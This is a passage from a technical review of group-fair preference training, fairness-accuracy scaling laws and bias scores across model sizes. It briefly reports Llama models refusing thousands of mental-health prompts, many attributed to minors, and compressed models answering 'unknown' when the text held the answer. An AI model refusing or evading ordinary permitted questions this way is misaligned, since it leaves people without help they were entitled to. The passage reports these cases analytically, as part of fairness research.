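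A single fixed α can favor lagging groups in this way, although APPA's developers argue that it cannot. In Park's rule with α = −10, each group's influence is proportional to exp(−10 · r_i), which for these scores gives exactly the 67, 24 and 9% in the table. APPA's actual contribution is to base the weights on which group has been behind over many questions, whereas Park's rule uses only the current question.

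The minimum rule has no memory either. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), an earlier test by the same team, defines the rule as taking the lowest group score separately for each question. Training then raises the average of these lows, while the worst-group score is the lowest of the groups' averages. Suppose Egypt is lowest on half the questions and Japan on the other half, while Nigeria is never lowest but always close to it. Nigeria could have the worst average and still get no weight. This may partly explain why APPA often beats the minimum rule on the worst-group score, which the minimum rule seems designed to raise.

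Because the groups calculate their own scores, they also have a reason to under-report them. A group that reported its scores 0.1 too low would increase its weight by the same factor of 2.7. Park and colleagues designed costs that make honest reporting the best strategy for people who might otherwise misreport their preferences to influence the result, but APPA's weighting rule includes no such costs.

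### The fairness index

APPA stops adjusting the weights once the groups' scores are sufficiently equal. It measures equality by

FI = 1/(1 + CoV²),

where CoV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. This is the index that Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1998), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, proposed for shared computer systems. It equals 1 when all groups have the same score. APPA computes it for each question and averages over questions. At 0.99 or above, the server goes back to a plain average.

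In the earlier test, the threshold was 0.9. The index for the distribution task was already about 0.97 before reinforcement learning began, so the adaptive rule would have done little besides average the groups' scores. Consistent with this, when the scores measured cosine similarity, the adaptive and average rules produced the same rank correlations with the groups' preferences, 0.28 on average and 0.19 for the worst group.

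### Results on three models

The APPA experiments used Gemma-2-2B from Google, Llama-3.2-3B from Meta and Qwen3-0.6B from Alibaba. Each model was fine-tuned on example answers and then trained with PPO under each of the three rules. To fit each run on a single GPU, the models' parameters were stored at 4-bit precision and only small added matrices were trained.

For distributions, the score is 1 minus the distance between the model's answer and the group's predicted answer. The distance is a Jensen–Shannon measure for GlobalOpinionQA and a normalized Wasserstein distance for OpinionQA. For rankings, the score is a "Borda" score that gives credit for each option in exactly the right place. With four options, the places are worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so a random order scores 0.25 on average.

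Each cell below gives the average score followed by the worst-group score.

| Task and model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA distributions, Qwen 0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| GlobalOpinionQA distributions, Gemma 2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| GlobalOpinionQA distributions, Llama 3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
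| OpinionQA distributions, Gemma 2B | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| OpinionQA distributions, Llama 3B | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| GlobalOpinionQA rankings, Qwen 0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| GlobalOpinionQA rankings, Gemma 2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| GlobalOpinionQA rankings, Llama 3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
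| OpinionQA rankings, Qwen 0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |
| OpinionQA rankings, Gemma 2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| OpinionQA rankings, Llama 3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

APPA has a higher worst-group score than the average rule in all eleven rows, and a higher average score in ten. The exception is Gemma on OpinionQA rankings, where APPA's average score is 0.015 lower and its worst-group score is 0.006 higher.

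APPA's developers highlight a gain of up to 28% in worst-group score over averaging. This figure comes from Gemma on GlobalOpinionQA rankings, where the worst group scores 0.359 with averaging and 0.461 with APPA. But the worst group's score was 0.434 before any training. It fell to 0.329 after training on example answers, and averaging recovered only a little of the loss. APPA's gain over the untrained model is 6%.

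APPA beats the average rule on the average score ten times, which is surprising because the average rule optimizes that score directly. The average rule's runs must have stopped short of the best possible result, so part of APPA's advantage reflects unfinished or unlucky training under the average rule.

The minimum rule shows the fairness trade-off more often. Compared with averaging, it raises the worst-group score and lowers the average in four of the eleven rows. The largest loss is for Llama on GlobalOpinionQA rankings, where the average falls by 0.075 and the worst-group score rises by 0.014. The rule raises both scores in four other rows and neither in the remaining three.

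The minimum rule also gives a better worst-group score than APPA in two rows, Llama and Qwen on OpinionQA rankings. The differences are 0.009 and 0.007, and all four scores are close to the score for a random order of four options, so these two results provide very little evidence about either rule.

### Three sizes and three families

Qwen, the smallest model, differs most clearly from the others. On GlobalOpinionQA distributions, it scores 0.726 with the average rule, about 0.1 below its score with APPA, while the gap for Gemma and Llama is 0.022. On OpinionQA distributions, Qwen's average score is higher with the minimum rule (0.823) than with APPA (0.780), whereas the larger models score higher with APPA.

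These results do not clearly show that small models need a stronger push toward the worst-served group while larger ones do well with milder methods. The APPA paper attributes the OpinionQA result to capacity, arguing that the small model responds too weakly to the Wasserstein reward for the adaptive weights to steer it. But the same model reached 0.823 with the same kind of reward under the minimum rule, so it evidently had the capacity for that score. On OpinionQA rankings, APPA also gave Qwen a higher average than the minimum rule did.

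The GlobalOpinionQA result looks more like a failed training run than a conflict between countries. Before PPO, Qwen's average score was 0.730 and its worst-group score was 0.724. PPO with the average rule lowered both scores, and the model became worse at producing answers in the required format.

APPA's weights can hardly explain the difference. At the start, the worst-served country was only 0.006 behind the average, so its weight would be about 1.06 times that of a country with an average score. By the end of APPA's run, the gap was 0.015 and the ratio about 1.16. Weights this close to equal make APPA's reward nearly the same as the average rule's, but one run finished at 0.824 and the other at 0.726. The published results give one figure per combination, with no spread over repeated runs, so chance could explain the difference, especially for worst-group scores. The weights matter much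 more on OpinionQA, where Gemma's worst-served group started 0.121 behind the average and would have had more than three times the weight of an average group.

Even perfectly reliable scores would not isolate the effect of size, because Gemma, Llama and Qwen also differ in training data, architecture and instruction tuning. Google, for example, trained Gemma-2-2B partly to imitate larger models. Before the group training, the average scores on GlobalOpinionQA distributions were 0.730 for Qwen, 0.682 for Gemma and 0.664 for Llama, the reverse of their order by size. The other differences between the models could explain this order, so it does not show that larger models understand countries less well.

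The minimum rule's results show how misleading such an inference could be. On both ranking tasks, the rule raised Qwen's average and worst-group scores, but for Llama it raised the worst-group score and greatly lowered the average. This difference could be an effect of size, which would mean that the trade-off gets worse as models grow, but it could just as well come from differences between Alibaba's and Meta's models, or between two training runs.

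A proper test of the effect of size would apply all three rules to several sizes of one family, with several runs at each size. The developers chose three families to make sure that their findings did not depend on a single architecture. The design serves that purpose, since APPA beats averaging for the worst-served group in every family. But the models differ in size by only a factor of five, while Kimi K3 is about 35 times larger than Llama-3.2-3B even counting only its active parameters.

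### How much the near-perfect fairness scores mean

APPA's fairness index on GlobalOpinionQA distributions is above 0.999 for all three models, but high values are easy to reach. If seven groups score 0.88 and an eighth scores 0.63, the index is still 0.991, which is high enough for APPA to stop adjusting the weights. The index also rises when every score rises by the same amount. It is 0.90 for two groups at 0.2 and 0.4, and 0.98 for two groups at 0.7 and 0.9, although the gap is 0.2 in both cases.

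The index also does not follow the worst-group score closely. On GlobalOpinionQA distributions, Gemma's worst-served country is 0.027 below the average under the average rule and 0.026 below it under the minimum rule, but the index rises from 0.970 to 0.9995. The index measures differences on individual questions, which can cancel out over a whole survey.

APPA also charts the scores of eight countries separately, and Gemma scores between 0.88 and 0.89 for each. But its average over all countries is 0.861 and its lowest score is 0.843, so the worst-served country is apparently not among the eight. The worst-served American group is apparently also missing from the chart of eight American groups. That chart includes Republicans, conservatives, Protestants and Southerners, who overlap a great deal, but no Democrats or liberals.

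A more basic limit is that the prompt never specifies a group. It contains an instruction to give higher scores to options that "a typical group is more likely to choose", followed by the question and its options. The model therefore gives one answer for all the groups, and the lower bound on the error of a shared answer applies.

That bound also implies that if one answer is close to every group's target, the targets must be close to one another. With APPA, Gemma's worst normalized Wasserstein score on GlobalOpinionQA is 0.898, so the shared answer is on average at most 0.102 from any country's target. Any two countries' targets are therefore at most 0.204 apart on average, which on a yes-or-no question would be a difference of 20 percentage points. The same calculation for OpinionQA gives a maximum of 0.316.

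The earlier test on Gemma-2-2B puts a tighter limit on how far apart the groups' targets are. Srewa and colleagues also tried a maximum rule there, which rewards the model only for pleasing the best-served group on each question and so should serve the other groups poorly. Yet with cosine similarity as the reward, the average, minimum, maximum and adaptive rules all ended with the same Wasserstein distances, 0.05 on average and 0.06 for the worst group. No two countries' targets can therefore be more than 0.12 apart on average, so the groups are not asking for very different things, and it makes little difference which one the training favors. Srewa and colleagues concede that the survey may be "relatively conducive to cross-group alignment".

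Gemma's fairness index on GlobalOpinionQA distributions before training is difficult to reconcile with such close targets. It was 0.939, equivalent to a spread among countries of about a quarter of the mean score on a typical question, and one answer can score so unevenly only if the targets are far apart. But APPA then reduced the spread to about 2%, and while one answer can easily be equally far from two distant targets, it can rarely be equally far from many. The averages don't explain this conflict, which is one more reason not to rely on the index.

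The targets may differ less between countries than the survey answers do, because they are a predictor's output. When a predictor has seen only a few of a group's answers, its most accurate prediction is often close to how groups answer in general. Such predictions understate the unusual opinions that make a group hard to serve. The predictor's training could add to this, since groups with more data have more influence on the shared parameters.

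The developers also use the predictor's targets to score the finished model. If the predictor is wrong about Egypt, a model that copies the error gets a high score for Egypt. A worst-group score of 0.843 therefore measures agreement with the predicted answers for the worst-served country, and the model might agree less with actual Egyptians or Nigerians. Developers could measure the difference by scoring the model against the real survey shares on questions that a country did answer.

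APPA's experiments are thus an easy test of group-fair training. One answer could serve all of these groups fairly well, so there was little unavoidable conflict between them, and much of the difference between the rules came from how successfully each run trained the model. A larger model might train more reliably and erase the differences between the rules, but that would not show how it handles groups whose targets are 0.50 apart.

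## Predicting a large model's fairness–accuracy frontier from small models

The group-fair training runs described so far used models far smaller than frontier models, so it would be useful to predict a large model's result from small ones. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula that does this for classifiers, models that make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to interview a job applicant.

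Their question comes from US employment law. Once an employer has shown that a discriminatory hiring tool serves a business need, the plaintiff must prove that a less discriminatory alternative would have met that need equally well. If the tool is a large AI model, proving this could require training an alternative model, which few plaintiffs have the money or data to do.

### The frontier between loss and disparity

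The formula relates a model's loss to the gap, Δ, between two groups. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the true answer. Δ is the difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities of "yes". If a model gives one group's applicants an average of 60% and the other's 50%, Δ is 0.10.

Each model is then a point on a chart of loss against gap. The Pareto frontier is the curve of the lowest loss that a model of a given size, trained on a given amount of data, can reach at each gap. If the employer's model lies well above the curve, a less discriminatory model with the same loss exists, and the plaintiff doesn't have to build it. The slope of the curve measures the fairness trade-off in this setting, which is how much extra loss a developer must accept to narrow the gap.

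Slightly rearranged, the law is

loss(Δ) = C1 + C2/N^C3 + C2/D^C4 + S(Δ), where

S(Δ) = C5 · { −C6·log(1 − m) − (1 − C6)·log m + C6·m/[2(1 − m)] + (1 − C6)·(1 − m)/(2m) }

and m = C7 − Δ. The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training examples.
- C1 is a constant part of the loss. C2 sets how much loss a model has because N and D are limited, and C3 and C4 set how fast that loss shrinks as they grow.
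- C7 is the advantaged group's average predicted chance of "yes", so m is the disadvantaged group's.
- C5 is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, and C6 is the share of that group whose true answer is "no".

### How the derivation separates size from disparity

Cen and colleagues start by assuming that a person with features X has a true answer of "yes" with probability σ(g(X) − ζA). The function g can be almost any function, A is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for the other, and ζ is a penalty that lowers the disadvantaged group's probability of a "yes". The derivation has five steps.

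1. Finding the best model at each gap directly is very hard. So imagine training a model in the ordinary way on artificial data with a different ζ. A smaller penalty in the data gives a smaller gap in the model. This is only a device for the proof, and no developer has to train on such data.
2. Split the model's loss on the real data into three parts: the loss of a perfect predictor, the mismatch between the real and artificial data (a Kullback–Leibler divergence), and the misfit, which is how far the model falls short of a perfect predictor on the data it was trained on.
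3. Assume that the misfit depends on the type of model and the amount of data but not on ζ. Assume also that it shifts both groups' average predictions equally, so the model's gap equals the gap in the artificial data.
4. The mismatch varies only with the disadvantaged group's predictions, because ζ doesn't affect anyone else. An inequality about covariances, a second-order Taylor approximation and the largest variance that predictions between 0 and 1 can have, m(1 − m), together give an approximate upper bound on the mismatch that depends only on m.
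5. Replace m with C7 − Δ.

The result is S(Δ) plus a term for the misfit. Cen and colleagues use the power law in N and D that earlier research found for language models' loss as the form of that term. The bound is fairly loose. The covariance step is exact only if everyone in the disadvantaged group gets the same prediction, and the variance step only if every prediction is 0 or 1.

Only the terms with N and D change with scale. As a model grows, the whole frontier shifts to lower loss without changing shape, so narrowing the gap by a given amount raises the loss equally at every size. The trade-off therefore persists by this report's definition, but only because step 3 assumes it. The formula is evidence that the trade-off persists in large models only if experiments support that assumption.

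### Tests on four small networks

Cen and colleagues ran the experiments on synthetic data. They drew 10,000 points with 20 random features each and assigned each point to a group by applying a cutoff to a combination of its first two features. This deliberately violates the theorem's assumption that features and group are independent. A fixed random network served as g. The disadvantaged group made up 20% of the points in one dataset, with ζ = 0.5, and 40% in the other, with ζ = 2.

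They trained networks with 8,080, 28,960, 109,120 and 423,040 parameters to minimize the loss plus λ times the gap. For each size, they trained three networks at each of 100 values of λ, for a total of 1,200 networks per dataset. They included negative values, which reward a gap, to check that the curve turns upward again when the gap gets too large. They took the lower edge of the cloud of points as the measured frontier.

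For the first dataset, one set of fitted constants is C1 = −0.285, C2 = 55, C3 = 0.7, C4 = 0.5, C5 = 0.16, C6 = 0.11 and C7 = 0.92. For the smallest network with D = 10,000, the terms that don't involve Δ add up to −0.285 + 55/8,080^0.7 + 55/10,000^0.5 = −0.285 + 0.101 + 0.550 = 0.366. At a gap of 0.10, m is 0.82 and S is 0.114, so the predicted loss is 0.480. For the largest network, 55/N^0.7 falls to 0.006 and the other terms stay the same.

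| Gap Δ | Predicted loss, 8,080 parameters | Predicted loss, 423,040 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.480 | 0.385 |
| 0.05 | 0.491 | 0.397 |
| 0 | 0.530 | 0.435 |

(The networks trained on only 6,500 of the 10,000 points. But with D = 6,500, this set of constants and another that the paper gives for the same networks would differ by about 0.24 in loss, while with 10,000 they nearly agree. The choice doesn't affect differences within the table.)

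Closing the gap completely raises the loss by 0.050 at either size, and more than three quarters of that increase comes from the second half of the reduction. The larger model with no gap still has a lower loss than the smaller one with a gap of 0.10. Replacing the small model with the large one can therefore improve both the loss and the gap, even though the trade-off between them hasn't changed.

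Cen and colleagues show the curve's fit in charts and judge it good but imperfect, but they give no numerical error. The constants above come from a fit to all four sizes, so the table does not test extrapolation. They also fitted the curve to the smallest network alone and extended it to the others. The extended curve lay below the larger networks' measured frontiers, by design, and they suggest that these networks were not trained as well as they could have been. They may be right, but a plaintiff who relied on the curve would be claiming that a better model exists when none of the trained networks had reached the curve. A fit to one size also can't determine C3, which describes how loss changes between sizes.

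The two fits also give different estimates of the trade-off. On the first dataset, C5 is 0.16 in one fit and 0.12 in the other, so closing a gap of 0.10 reduces accuracy by either 0.050 or 0.037. In theory, C5 is the disadvantaged group's share, so it should double from 0.2 in the first dataset to 0.4 in the second. Instead, the fitted values fall by half, to 0.08 and 0.06. The formula evidently has about the right shape, but its derivation doesn't predict how steep the curve will be.

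The experiments also didn't vary the amount of data, so they can't separate C1 from the data term. With unlimited data, the constants above would give the largest network a loss of about −0.16 at a gap of 0.10, which is impossible because cross-entropy can't be negative. The tests support only a narrower claim, that one curve moved up or down matched the measured frontiers reasonably well across a 52-fold range of network sizes. The largest of these networks is almost 5,000 times smaller than Gemma-2B.

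### From classifiers to preference-trained text generators

The gap in the formula is the wrong target for pluralistic alignment. If Egyptians and Japanese people disagree about a question, a model that gives both groups the same answers has a gap of zero and misrepresents at least one of them. Δ would have to become something like the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups' errors, and the proof would need redoing. For such a law to predict a frontier model's trade-off, at least five things would have to be true:

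1. **Each group's error is measurable on a common scale.** A hiring dataset has one true answer per applicant, whereas preference data has no answer that is correct for everyone. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) argues that scaling laws can hide poor performance for some communities, whose values may conflict with those of others.
2. **The errors follow a power law.** *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that narrow metrics can have inflection points, or even get worse and then better with scale. Ordinary performance can deviate too. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-Scaling Laws*, analyzed more than 400 models and found that improvement slows down in large ones when the data is redundant or the training budget poorly divided.
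3. **The misfit is the same whichever group the training favors.**
4. **Training gets close to the best possible model at every size.** APPA's comparison runs apparently did not, since the average rule usually lost on the average score.
5. **Post-training has the same effect at every size.** *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) gives a counterexample from outside demographics. Told that a user will flip a fair coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one, post-trained models expect the harmless task too often. Within most model families this bias grows with size, but the base models show almost none at any size. A curve fitted to base models would have missed it.

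The prediction's accuracy depends mostly on whether the misfit stays constant as models grow. When every group must get the same answer, the groups' views conflict whatever the model's size, so a frontier with a fixed shape is a reasonable first guess. When the prompt names the group, the conflict comes from the model's own limits, so the extra misfit from serving both groups should be smaller in a large model than in a small one. Because the law assumes constant misfit, it would probably overstate how much accuracy a frontier model loses to fairness when the prompt names the group.

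### HALF's fairness scores by size

The formula also predicts that larger models trained only for accuracy would have the same disparity as smaller ones, because with the constants above, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.13 at every size. Bias scores of released models provide a rough check on this prediction, but they can't be used to determine the slope of the frontier, because each model is a single point that may lie well above it.

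*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui et al., 2025) scored eight models on 12 datasets, grouped by how much harm a biased answer could do. Medicine, law, hiring and mental health count as severe; education, recommendations and translation as moderate; and news summaries and general chatbots as mild. Three of the models are Meta's Llamas with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives their fairness scores out of 100, where higher is fairer.

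| Tasks | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm, as stated in the text | 45.7 | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| Severe harm, recalculated from the dataset scores | 45.7 | 42.0 | 44.5 |
| Severe harm, recalculated without the dataset SAD | 42.0 | 46.4 | 51.0 |
| Moderate harm | 37.7 | 46.3 | 26.7 |
| Mild harm | 41.0 | 52.7 | 55.0 |

Mekky and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently fairer, and describe their comparison as within the Llama 3.2 family. But the 8B model comes from the earlier Llama 3.1 release, so any change between 3B and 8B could come from differences between the releases. Only the 1B and 3B models share a release. From 1B to 3B, scores rise on moderate- and mild-harm tasks, but the severe-harm result depends on which figures one uses.

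The flat severe-harm line also depends heavily on SAD, a mental-health dataset in which the model identifies sources of stress in a message. The 3B model refused more than 6,200 of these prompts and the 8B model more than 9,900, and the scoring treats a refusal as a wrong answer. Without SAD, fairness on severe-harm tasks rises with model size. Excluding SAD is debatable, though, because most of the refused messages were attributed to minors, and refusing to help one age group is also unequal treatment.

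Mekky and colleagues attribute the fall at 8B on moderate-harm tasks to recommendations and translation. The 8B model does score worse than the 1B model on both. But its recommendation score is slightly higher than the 3B model's (0.21 against 0.16), and the largest drop from 3B to 8B is in education, from 0.87 to 0.43. Because the group has only three datasets, that drop alone lowers the average by about 15 points.

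HALF converts each raw result into a score between 0 and 1 based on how it compares with the other seven models' results, so adding a ninth model would change every score. The raw results are easier to interpret. In résumé screening, adding a phrase about gender and ethnicity reversed the 1B model's decision 37.0% of the time, the 3B model's 30.5% and the 8B model's 19.3%. In translation, the average advantage for sentences that fit gender stereotypes was about 0.39 for the 1B model, 0.38 for the 3B and 0.50 for the 8B. The 8B model therefore did best of the three in résumé screening and worst in translation, and either its size or the change of release could be the reason.

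Low disparity can also just mean that a model is bad at the task for everyone. One of the legal datasets asks which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a court found violated, with cases grouped by the state that was sued:

| Model | Average accuracy (F1, out of 100) | Worst group's accuracy | HALF fairness score for the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 12.3 | 9.8 | 0.75 |
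| Llama 8B | 24.8 | 22.4 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.2 | 53.8 | 0.33 |

GPT-4.1 gets by far the worst fairness score because the gap between its groups is larger, yet its worst-served group does about twice as well as the better-served group does with Llama 8B. GPT-4.1 ranks first instead of last when models are compared by worst-group score. Studies that report only gaps can therefore make scale look harmful to groups that it helps.

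### Bias by size within one family in 2026

Later studies compare models more carefully, and their results depend on the test. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) tested several sizes of three model families on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about short scenes involving people from different groups. Some scenes don't give enough information to answer the question, so the right answer is "unknown". Bias had no simple trend with size, but accuracy rose steadily, from 49% for Qwen3 0.6B to 89% for Qwen3 8B, and from 39% for Gemma-3 1B to 92% for Gemma-3 12B.

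Paxton and colleagues also found that a model can get a low bias score by evading questions. They compressed the models by storing the parameters at lower precision. In 26 of 50 cases the compressed model gave fewer biased answers, but in 20 of those 26 it also answered "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. A group-fairness score that rewards neutral answers would have the same weakness.

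Bias seems to grow with model size when a model has to choose between groups. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions in two ways, such as whether a school should hire Mary and whether it should hire Mary or James. Nothing in the prompt favored either candidate. They measured how far each model leaned toward one gender and correlated this with size across 12 models. For direct comparisons, the correlation was 0.69, 0.71 and 0.82 on three benchmarks and not statistically significant on two others. Asking about one person at a time reduced the 0.82 correlation to 0.02.

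The models' preferences did not always follow the stereotype, and on that same benchmark they favored women. Part of the effect may come from reasoning, since models showed much stronger preferences when prompted to think step by step. The correlations mix several model families, but Marcuzzi and colleagues report that larger models usually had stronger preferences within families too. The direct comparisons resemble a conflict between groups over a single answer more closely than the other tests do, so the result is a reason not to assume that scale alone will ease such conflicts.

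Results are no more regular for models that take images as well as text. In *Melange* (2026), moving a question from text to images lowers fairness by 0.345 in the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL and by 0.098 in the 72B version, but other families don't follow this pattern. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that racial bias rises with size when models write stories (a correlation of 0.90) and falls with size when they answer exam-style questions (−0.76), even within the same families.

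A trend can change direction when models are compared by capability instead of size. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much more benevolent models' answers are than people's, including excessive optimism about fairness. This bias grows with model size but falls slightly as benchmark scores rise, though capability explains only 16% of the variation. Outsiders usually know a closed frontier model's capability but not its size, so they can't tell which trend to extend.

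The most relevant evidence on preference training covers 24 reward models and DPO-trained models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) finds that a model's base family is a better predictor of how well it avoids stereotypes than its rank on a standard reward benchmark. Within a family, benchmark score no longer predicts how well a model avoids stereotypes about race and religion. An auditor extrapolating a fairness frontier would therefore need small models from the same family as the large one, and developers of closed models rarely release them.

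## Predicting the opinions of different populations as compute grows

A team can separate the effect of model size from the effects of training data and method by training a whole family of models itself. Held, Hall and colleagues did this in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025). In July 2026, researchers studying social simulation reused part of that family to measure how well models predict the opinions of people in different countries.

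Neither project involved preference training, but both are relevant to whether more compute helps a model learn and use the differences between groups named in a prompt.

### Eighty-five models trained on the same text

Held and colleagues trained 85 models on DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages, and 170 more on two other collections. They set several compute budgets between 10^18 and 10^20 floating-point operations. Within each budget, they trained models of different sizes, with more text for the smaller ones so that every model used the same amount of compute. The best model at each budget shows what is achievable with that much compute.

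All of these models are small. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and a common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, 10^20 operations are enough to train a model with about 0.9 billion parameters. The controlled experiment therefore stays within the range of model sizes on which researchers have already tested group-fair training.

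The simulation researchers gave the 85 DCLM models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of values and beliefs. Each prompt names a country, lists a respondent's sex, generation, education, social class and a few other answers, and asks a new question, such as how important family is. The model's prediction is the probability it assigns to each answer option. Researchers put similar persona prompts to commercial models, but the DCLM models were base models, so post-training had not narrowed their range of answers.

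To learn about larger models, the simulation researchers also tested 35 open-weight base models with up to 70 billion parameters. Other developers had trained these models on different data, so compute alone could not explain the differences between them. The researchers instead used general ability, which they measured with the first principal component of the models' benchmark scores. This component captured 62% of the variation in the scores.

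The forecasts use the 85 controlled models to estimate how fast the error falls as compute grows, and the 35 released models to estimate how large the error still is in bigger models. For tasks scored by accuracy, they also use the released models to estimate how much accuracy rises when the error falls by a given amount.

### What the error measure captures

The simulation researchers measured error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

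KL = Σ p · log(p/q),

where p is the share of survey respondents who chose an option, q is the probability that the model gave it, and the sum runs over all the options. A perfect match gives 0, and there is no upper limit. Here are three invented yes-or-no questions, with total variation distance (TVD) for comparison:

| Respondents who say yes | Model's prediction | TVD | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
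| 30% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 35% | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The last two predictions are both off by five percentage points, but KL is more than 20 times higher when the model gives almost no probability to an opinion that one person in twenty holds. KL is therefore well suited to measuring how well a model predicts minority opinions within a country. Accuracy is much less suitable because a model can raise it by always predicting the most common answer.

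### Compute, general ability and training text

In the controlled models, more compute reduced the error for every country tested. Compute explained 85% of the variation in error overall and about 90% for Myanmar. Since all 85 models were trained on the same collection of text, this is good evidence that scale itself helps, at least up to about a billion parameters.

The released models still made large errors. The best average KL that any of them reached for a country ranged from 0.23 for India to 0.48 for Myanmar. If a population splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, predicting 80–20 gives a KL of 0.22, and predicting 89–11 gives 0.47.

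Some of the difference between countries may come from how much people in each country agree. A model that gives both answers to a question equal probability has a KL of 0 when opinion is evenly split but 0.37 when 90% of people agree, so a model that knows nothing about either country will have a higher KL in the one with more consensus.

Differences in general ability explained 60% of the variation in prediction error between released models for Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. The simulation researchers take this as a sign that scaling will improve predictions more slowly for underrepresented populations.

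These percentages aren't enough to establish that conclusion, because they measure how closely the models cluster around a line, not how steep the line is. Error could fall as fast with general ability for Pakistan as for Canada, but with more scatter because of other differences between models, such as how much Pakistani text each was trained on. For the slopes to be equal, though, the variance from those other differences would have to be about 22 times as large for Pakistan as for Canada, so a shallower slope probably explains at least part of the weak fit.

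The amount of training text about a country is a likely cause. The simulation researchers counted mentions of large cities in a one-billion-token sample of DCLM. Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times, Indian cities 12,601 times, Pakistani cities 3,627 times and Myanmar's cities 761 times. General ability predicted a model's error better for countries whose cities appeared more often (rank correlation 0.8).

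The published counts cover only eight countries, and countries with few mentions differ from Canada in many other ways. Most of the released models were also trained on text other than DCLM, so the counts are only a proxy for their training data. The correlation fits the explanation well but doesn't rule out others.

For Canada, prediction error correlated most strongly with scores on benchmarks of everyday common sense (−0.78 for Winograd and −0.73 for HellaSwag). Its correlation with HumanEval, a programming benchmark, was only −0.38. Better programming scores may therefore be a weak sign that a new frontier model predicts public opinion well.

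### The forecast for Myanmar

The simulation researchers estimate that KL for Myanmar would approach zero with as little as 83 times the compute. In the controlled models, KL for Myanmar falls by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in compute. The best released model has a KL of 0.48, so reaching zero at that rate would take 0.48/0.25 = 1.92 tenfold increases, or about 83 times the compute.

This arithmetic treats 0.25 as the amount of KL that each tenfold increase in compute removes. But the study states its scaling law as a power law, in which each tenfold increase multiplies the error by the same factor. If −0.25 is the exponent, that factor is 10^−0.25, or about 0.56, and the two readings soon diverge:

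| Compute, relative to the best released model | KL if each tenfold increase removes 0.25 | KL under a power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 83 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | −0.27 (impossible) | 0.09 |

The caption to the plotted fits describes the improvement as "log-linear". Taken literally, this means a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which supports the arithmetic behind the figure of 83. However, Held and colleagues use the same word for power laws, so the caption could mean either.

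A rough calculation suggests that the straight line is more plausible than the power law, but that neither holds for large models. Yi-1.5-34B, one of the released models, has 34 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 operations. If the best model for Myanmar used about as much compute, extending the straight line back from a KL of 0.48 to 10^20 operations gives a KL of about 1.4, while extending the power law gives about 4.4. Assigning equal probability to four options never gives a KL above 1.39.

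A tiny model can do worse than an even guess, for example by favoring whichever option comes first, but an average of 4.4 would be extraordinary, and even 1.4 is suspiciously high. Most likely, either error falls more slowly in large models than it did in the controlled ones, or differences in training data affect error more than compute does. The weak relation between general ability and error for Myanmar in the released models fits either explanation.

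The straight line is also least reliable near zero, where the forecast uses it, because KL can't be negative. Survey sampling adds error too. If only ten people with a given demographic profile answered a four-option question, even a model that predicted the true distribution exactly would have an average KL of about 0.15.

The forecast also extrapolates a long way. On the same assumption about compute, 83 times more would be about 6 × 10^25 operations, or 600,000 times the largest controlled budget. The simulation researchers cite earlier work in which an extrapolation held up over a factor of 300, and they ask readers to treat their own numbers as rough magnitudes. Developers have already trained models with more than 6 × 10^25 operations, so one of them could test the forecast directly by running the survey on a base model trained with that much compute.

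### Fine-tuning on tasks that scale poorly

If predictions of a population's opinions improve little with scale because the model has seen little text about that population, training on the population's own answers might help. The simulation researchers tested this idea only on behavior in psychology experiments, not on opinions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion) on transcripts of people making choices, then looked at five tasks on which scale had helped little.

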